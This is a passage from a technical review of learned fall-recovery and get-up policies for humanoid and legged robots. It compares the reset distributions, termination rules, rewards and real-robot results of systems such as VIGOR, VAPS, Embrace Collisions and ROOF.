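The real Tiangong 3.0 is 1.7 metres tall and weighs 64.5 kilograms, nearly twice as much as a G1. It walked outdoors for about 10 minutes under random commands without falling, ran on a treadmill set to speeds of up to 9.3 kilometres per hour, and was then kicked by the researchers.

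| Result of the kick | While standing | While walking | While running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed up | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Fell and recovered | 34 | 1 | 3 |
| Hardware protection stopped the test | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total kicks | 47 | 10 | 11 |

The robot got up after all 38 falls in which the policy kept control, and it resumed its commanded motion after the four falls during walking or running. In 30 timed recoveries, getting up took 2.6 seconds on average. Nine more kicks triggered the robot's impact protection, which ended the test before the policy could respond. Nobody measured the force of the kicks, but those nine may have caused the hardest impacts, so the 38 recoveries only show what the robot can do after falls too mild to trigger the protection. Four falls during walking or running are also too few to estimate a success rate.

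#### Switching gradually

A fixed boundary between upright and fallen can cause problems when a robot's posture is close to it. *UniReLo* also trains one policy with several motion priors, but blends them according to how close the robot is to a stable stance. On flat ground, 97 percent of robots got up and walked on with a version that always used the single most relevant prior, compared with 98 percent with blending. On a 15-degree slope, the figures were 76 and 89 percent. On a real G1, the version without blending kept returning to get-up movements after the robot was standing, until it fell again.

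The choice of fallen starts mattered even more. Replacing *UniReLo*'s weighted choice with uniform sampling lowered success by 6 percentage points on flat ground and 24 on the steep slope. ReLoco uses a fixed boundary and still succeeded about 97 percent of the time, so abrupt switching may do harm mainly on ground where standing up is precarious.

### VIGOR: one policy from the fall to standing

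Azulay, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids*, divide the skills differently. Their system, VIGOR, uses one policy to soften a fall, handle the impact and stand up, but it doesn't walk. They argue that these phases belong together because how a robot lands determines which supports it can use to get up.

The policy learns from nine recordings of people falling and getting up on flat ground. Episodes start at a random moment of a random recording, so some begin as the robot loses balance and others when it is already on the ground. Sometimes the simulator switches off several motors for a moment before the policy takes control, and the robot drops into a position that no recording contains. Training then moves to slopes, stairs and rough ground.

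A teacher policy receives target poses from the recordings and the exact shape of the ground. A student policy learns to reproduce the teacher's actions using only a depth camera on the head and the robot's joint and orientation sensors. The student starts from unstable states, which biases it toward regaining balance. Without that bias, the robot might throw itself down when nothing was wrong, because the recordings contain deliberate falls.

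Across the simulated terrains, VIGOR stood up from 90.8 percent of fallen starts and recovered from 91.3 percent of starts near the onset of a fall. Without the camera, the rates were 74.3 and 80.6 percent. The existing policies in the comparison did much worse, including the blind one from *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), whose rates were 35.3 and 22.1 percent. Azulay and colleagues tested those policies without retraining them, so different training terrain could explain part of the gap.

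Azulay and colleagues ran five trials in each setting on a real G1, including pushes toward stairs and off a platform. To make sure the robot was falling, they left the policy off until the body had tilted by 20 degrees. A robot that also had to walk would need a similar rule for switching from walking to recovery, and another for switching back. They leave combining recovery with walking to future research, so VIGOR does not measure how much fallen starts would hurt a walking policy's performance.

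### VAPS: backup policies that start where they take over

*Continue, Abort, or Fall* (Ju, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the main policy unchanged and uses two backup policies for recovery. Its system, VAPS, supervises flips rather than walking. The main policy imitates one recorded flip, and its training episodes end as soon as the robot strays from the recording. The backups handle what happens after that point. An abort policy stops the flip and tries to land the robot on its feet, while a protective-fall policy lets the robot fall but shields its head and hands.

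#### Handoff states as a reset distribution

A backup policy on a real robot never chooses where it starts. It begins in whatever state the main policy leaves behind, often upside down and rotating fast. Its ideal reset distribution is therefore

reset(s) = probability that the robot is in state s when the main policy loses control

Ju and colleagues estimate this by running the finished main policy in simulation with random disturbances and saving snapshots of the robot's pose and speeds. Both backups start their training episodes from these handoff states, with extra weight on flight and landing, where recovery is harder.

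*Robot Crash Course* (2025) trains a falling policy from a broader range of starting states. It picks random body orientations and joint angles, discards poses that pass through the ground, and adds random speeds. This needs no main policy and covers more kinds of fall, but it spends training time on states that a particular flip would never produce.

The termination rules also change. Episodes for the protective-fall policy end only at the time limit or when the head touches the ground, because any other contact may be part of a good fall.

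#### Choosing when to give up

VAPS uses two more networks to predict whether the main policy and the abort policy could each continue for another second without any part of the robot except its feet touching the ground. The main policy stays in control while its predicted chance of doing so is above 20 percent. Below that, the abort policy takes over if its own chance is above 87 percent, and otherwise the robot falls protectively. During the same flip, the robot can't switch back from the abort policy to the main policy, or from a protective fall to either one.

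The predictors also depend on where their data start. Ju and colleagues found that starting the data from the states in which each policy actually takes over affected the switching decision more than network design, memory length and choice of sensors combined.

They tested VAPS on a simulated G1 doing front flips under strong disturbances.

| Controller | Completed the flip | Fell | Head hit the ground |
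|---|---|---|---|
| Main policy alone | 62.1% | 37.9% | 27.7% |
| With the abort policy only | 59.6% | 7.4% | 5.0% |
| With the protective fall only | 59.6% | 40.4% | 2.0% |
| Full VAPS | 59.6% | 26.1% | 1.6% |
| One policy with damage penalties | 61.9% | 37.9% | 24.0% |
| One policy copying VAPS, most protective version | 56.3% | 42.3% | 10.1% |

Supervision lowered the share of flips completed by 2.5 percentage points, because false alarms interrupted some that would have succeeded. The full system fell more often than the version with only the abort policy, because it falls deliberately in doubtful cases. But its falls were gentler, with an average peak force on the head of 29 newtons instead of 1,076. A robot with a sturdy head and expensive joints might be better off with the abort policy alone.

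The single policies did worse. When Ju and colleagues trained one from scratch with penalties for damage, it either avoided turning over or did not flip, another case of a policy earning easy reward by doing less. They had to start from the finished flip policy, and the penalties then had little effect. The copying policies learned some protective movements but not when to use them.

In side-flip trials on a real LimX Oli humanoid, the selected policy achieved its goal in 15 of 18 trials. Depending on the policy, that goal was to complete the flip, land on the robot's feet, or protect its head and hands.

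#### Sixteen unfinished policies

Handoff states come from one main policy, so a new main policy might leave the robot in states that the backups have never seen. To test this, Ju and colleagues retrained the flip from scratch, saved the policy every 2,000 updates, and ran VAPS on all 16 saved versions in simulation. The early versions could barely perform the flip. VAPS protected the head in all 16 and preserved whatever success each version had.

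According to Ju and colleagues, a new main policy requires retraining only the network that predicts its success, not the backups. Disturbing a competent policy had apparently produced enough variety to cover the mistakes of an incompetent one. But all 16 versions tested came from one training run, so the test doesn't show that the backups would work for a different movement such as walking.

### When to use one policy and when to use several

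A single policy suits walking robots because they rarely need to get up and walk at the same time. A robot must stand before it can follow a speed command, and a good recovery leaves it ready to walk. One network can also train on the whole sequence of stumbling, falling, getting up and walking on, without the risk of switching between policies at the wrong time. In the available measurements, the main drawback is longer training, provided that the designer keeps the rewards and motion priors for the two tasks separate. The effect on gait quality is still poorly understood.

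Separate policies make more sense when the goals conflict. A robot halfway through a flip has to commit to finishing it, landing early or falling safely, and each requires different movements from the same state. With separate policies, the main one also behaves exactly as it was tested, except when a false alarm triggers a backup, and designers can replace it without retraining the backups. ReLoco would need its walking tested again after any change to recovery.

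Neither approach has been compared with the strongest version of the other on the same task. VAPS outperformed single policies on flips, but nobody has compared ReLoco with a walking policy supervised by backups trained from that policy's own handoff states. Both approaches also depend on the disturbances in the simulator. ReLoco's falls come from sudden changes of speed, and VAPS's snapshots come from disturbed flips, so neither method would have produced the state of a robot that gets stuck walking under a low table.

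## Robots under obstacles or in whole-body contact: ROOF and Embrace Collisions

A humanoid that falls under a table can't use an ordinary get-up motion, because raising its torso pushes it into the tabletop. Standard walking setups exclude this situation because they end the episode on torso contact, never start an episode under an obstacle, and don't include a table in the simulator.

Removing only the rule that ends episodes on contact lets a robot practise on the floor, but doesn't add any obstacles above the floor. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations*, for example, training episodes continue through any collision and end early only if the joints or body move too fast. The robot can touch the ground with its whole body, but the environment contains no other objects.

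### Embrace Collisions: any body part may touch the floor

Zhuang and Zhao (2025), in *Embrace Collisions* (titled *Embrace Contacts* in the conference version), trained a Unitree G1 to copy motions such as getting up, crawling and breakdancing. A tilt or height limit would end these episodes almost at once, because the target motions violate it.

Their rule instead compares the robot with the target motion only when a target pose is due. The episode ends if the robot's base is more than 0.5 metres from its target, if its joints are off by more than 1 radian, or if its body has the wrong orientation. The paper gives the orientation limit as 1 radian (57 degrees) in one place and as a formula that works out to about 106 degrees in another. Between these checks, the robot can take any route to the next pose and touch the floor with any part of its body. It needs this freedom because the recordings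 come from human bodies, and some of the target poses float above the floor.

The rule still limits training in some states. If the robot stays on the floor while the target motion rises to standing, its pelvis ends up more than half a metre too low, and the next check ends the episode. A robot stuck under an object would get little practice for the same reason.

#### Commands for a robot in any orientation

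Walking commands such as "forward" become ambiguous when a robot lies down, because its body's forward direction, which is horizontal when it stands, points into the floor when it lies face down. Zhuang and Zhao therefore describe each target by the shift and single rotation that would take the robot's base from its current pose to the target pose. This works in any posture and avoids separate roll, pitch and yaw angles, which become unreliable at extreme tilts. The policy receives several upcoming targets at once, with the time left until each.

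#### Results in simulation and on a G1

A policy trained on a handful of floor motions got up in 94.3 percent of simulated runs. Another was trained with the same rewards on AMASS, a large collection of human motion in which people mostly stand, and it got up in 1.45 percent. It danced upright without failing but never went lower than a squat. Relaxing the termination rule achieved little when floor poses were rare in the data. The first policy was tested on the motions it had trained on, so the 94.3 percent doesn't measure performance on new ones.

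The real G1 performed getting-up, floor and dance motions with the policy running on its onboard computer. Zhuang and Zhao counted a run as successful if the robot finished the motion without hitting its head unexpectedly, but reported no success rate or number of trials. In one breakdance move, the simulated robot rose using only its leg and knee, while the real one had trouble balancing and needed its hands. The real robot's hands are soft rubber, but the simulator treated them as rigid.

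### Adding obstacles to the simulator

In *Locomotion Beyond Feet*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small humanoid to crawl under chairs and climb over walls. They built matching obstacles in simulation, including a digital copy of a chair, and varied their sizes. A policy designed for a 12-centimetre wall then worked on real walls from 9 to 14 centimetres high, whereas replaying the designed motion failed as soon as the height changed.

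*Robust Robot Walker* (2024) similarly trains a quadruped to get past thin bars, poles and small pits that its camera tends to miss, and *REACH* (2026) trains a G1 to crawl through confined spaces. All three systems train a robot to pass an obstacle while it can still move freely, but learning to recover from a fall under an obstacle requires different starting states.

### ROOF: getting up beneath an obstacle

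In *ROOF*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 to get up from beneath a flat plate measuring 90 by 64 centimetres. The plate was either guided or free. A guided plate can move only up and down, so the robot usually does best to move out sideways. A free plate can also slide and tip.

#### Where episodes start and when they end

Training has three stages. The robot first learns to get up on open ground, then to do so more smoothly, and encounters the plates only in the last stage. The table shows the share of each type of start in that stage.

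| Starting pose | Open ground | Under a guided plate | Under a free plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| Partway up | 20% | None | None |
| Nearly standing | 10% | None | None |

Seventy percent of episodes start in a low pose. Three-quarters of these poses come from recordings of people getting up, and the rest are generated poses with the robot lying on its back, front or either side. The robot always starts at rest, so the data don't include the moment when an object lands on it.

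In the last two stages, Lu and colleagues no longer end an episode when the robot reaches a standing position or when its movement differs too much from the recordings. The robot can therefore try again after a failed attempt and also practises staying up.

#### Making room while keeping support

The policy receives 93 numbers describing the robot's rotation, joints and previous output, none of which directly indicates an obstacle. But the reward uses the plate's location in the simulator.

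Seen from above, the plate and each of the robot's 29 collision shapes fit inside rectangles. If a shape's rectangle overlaps the plate's, its depth dᵢ is the shortest distance it would have to move along one of the two horizontal axes to get clear. The total is

D = d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₉

The robot earns a progress reward when D falls below its lowest value so far in the episode, or when the gap between robot and plate reaches a new maximum after every shape is clear:

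progress = h × [min(drop in D / 2.5 cm, 1) + ½ × min(growth in gap / 2 cm, 1)]

Here h is the fraction of the robot's hands that are providing support. If D drops by 1 centimetre, the reward before weighting is 0.4 with both hands providing support, 0.2 with one and 0 with neither. The reward applies only after the robot has touched the plate and while its head is no higher than 90 centimetres.

Pushing the plate away lowers D just as crawling out does, so the designers don't have to choose how the robot escapes. Rewarding the robot only when D reaches a new low prevents it from collecting reward by rocking back and forth.

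Other reward terms discourage brute force by penalizing the robot when a joint strains for a long time without moving, or when the robot presses on the plate with more than 300 newtons, a little less than a G1's weight.

### Do open-space get-up policies work under a plate?

Lu and colleagues tested HoST, HumanUP and an open-source controller that combines walking with recovery, without retraining any of them. A trial succeeded if the robot stood up within 20 seconds and stayed up for 3 seconds. The guided plate weighed 6 kilograms. The free plates weighed 6 to 18 kilograms and were up to 75 percent longer and wider than the plates used to train ROOF.

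| Policy | Open ground | Free plate | Guided plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoST | 98.7% | 80.9% | 59.8% |
| HumanUP | 97.6% | 74.4% | 34.4% |
| Walking and recovery controller | 68.1% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| ROOF | 100% | 98.6% | 88.5% |

Training from many fallen poses therefore only partly carries over to confined spaces. HoST and HumanUP almost always got up in the open, so their losses under the plates come from the obstruction. The third controller already struggled on open ground, which makes its low scores harder to interpret.

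The free plate makes the open-space policies look somewhat better than they are, because an ordinary attempt to rise can knock it aside. The test also counts a robot as successful if it stands while still touching the plate, so a robot that lifted a 6-kilogram guided plate all the way up would pass.

As Lu and colleagues point out, the comparison tests existing policies, not what HoST or HumanUP could learn if trained with obstacles. ROOF also uses different rewards and recordings. A cleaner test would be to run ROOF's own policy under a plate, using the version from the end of its second stage, before it had trained with plates. The paper doesn't report that test.

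#### An obstacle without a useful reward

When Lu and colleagues removed the geometric rewards but kept the plates, starting poses and episode rules, success under the guided plate fell from 88.5 to 18.9 percent. Success under free plates fell only to 83 percent.

The policy trained this way did much worse under the guided plate than HoST, which had never encountered one in training. Perhaps the penalties for straining and pressing hard discouraged this policy from lifting the plate, while nothing rewarded the first few centimetres of a sideways escape. Adding the obstacle to the simulator exposed the policy to the missing states, but it also needed feedback on which actions helped.

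### ROOF on a real G1

The real robot got up in all 20 trials on open ground and in 95 of 150 trials under obstacles. With a single object above it, such as a table, a board or an equipment case, it succeeded in 61 of 78 trials (78 percent). Under the table, which could not move, it got out in 27 of 35 trials. In the table recovery the paper illustrates, the robot rolled out past an edge.

With several objects, the robot succeeded in 34 of 72 trials (47 percent), and with a board on top of a ladder in only 7 of 29. As the robot pushed upward, an arm could slip between the rungs and catch at the forearm. The robot then either lifted the ladder with it or stalled. Timber trapped its limbs in a similar way. The robot had practised under a single flat plate, which has no gaps that can catch an arm, so it never encountered these states in training.

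Lu and colleagues didn't test the open-space policies under real obstacles, so the evidence that obstacle training helps comes from simulation.

### When no movement can free the robot

ROOF's robot can escape from its training plates by moving either the plates or itself, which a truly pinned robot can't do. Even the heaviest test plate can slide, and it weighs 18 kilograms, about half as much as a G1.

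Tests with added weight give some idea of when a robot's strength runs out. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* reports how often a simulated G1 got up with different payloads:

| Policy | 10 kg | 12 kg | 15 kg | 20 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoST | 78.4% | 61.0% | 35.6% | 5.0% |
| The paper's own policy | 75.6% | 72.6% | 60.2% | 21.2% |

The paper's own policy trained with payload changes of at most 1 kilogram, so better training might raise these figures, but above some weight the motors can't lift the robot whatever the policy does. A payload is also easier to handle than a pinning load because it moves with the robot and leaves its limbs free.

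#### Trapped robots in a forest

Ordinary walking policies get trapped outdoors in more ways than any of these simulations include. In *ForEnt*, Kirdwichai and Tarapore (2026) drove a Unitree Go2, a small quadruped, through 1.7 kilometres of woodland using a gait from Unitree RL Lab, and it got trapped 69 times. They set out to record failures, so the robot may get trapped less often on a typical forest walk.

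Trips over logs and branches caused 33 of the events, and vines or other vegetation caught the legs in 21. In 5, the feet sank into soft soil. In the other 10, the torso came to rest on a log or branch with the legs partly off the ground. The contact rule in the published Unitree quadruped settings would end a training episode at that point.

An operator freed the robot by remote control if possible, and otherwise lifted it out by hand. In the worst cases, the motors shut down to prevent damage or a sensor mount broke.

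#### What a safe response would involve

If a trapped robot cannot free itself, pushing harder drains the battery, heats the motors and may shift the load onto someone. A safer response would be to stop pushing after a set time, hold still with little torque and call for help. Switching off the motors could be dangerous if the robot's limbs are keeping the load off a person.

Entanglements are difficult to detect. Kirdwichai and Tarapore tested an existing method that checks for unexpected joint torques, and it detected only 17 percent of the entanglements across the dataset. The method assumes that the body moves steadily, which is often untrue in a forest.

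*Mapless, Stabilizing, and Anti-Stuck Flipper Control for Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026) describes a simpler rule for a tracked robot. If the robot is commanded to move but its measured position barely changes over half a second, it presses its flippers down to lift itself. After 8 seconds without success, it raises them for 2.5 seconds before it may try again. This limits the length of each attempt but not the number of attempts, so a pinned robot would also need a rule for giving up.

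ROOF has no such limit. In the worst 5 percent of its simulated obstacle trials, the most heavily loaded joint spent at least 16 of the trial's 23 seconds above 70 percent of its maximum torque while hardly moving. The policy receives information only about the current instant, so it can't directly measure how long the robot has been pushing. A time limit would require either a policy with memory or a separate program that supervises the policy.

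No published study appears to have trained a legged robot to respond safely to a load it cannot escape. A designer could start some episodes with the robot under such a load and reward it for relaxing its joints, much as HAFO rewards a hanging robot for keeping still. Other episodes would need loads that the robot can escape, because a policy trained only on inescapable loads would learn to relax the joints even under a table that the robot could roll out from.
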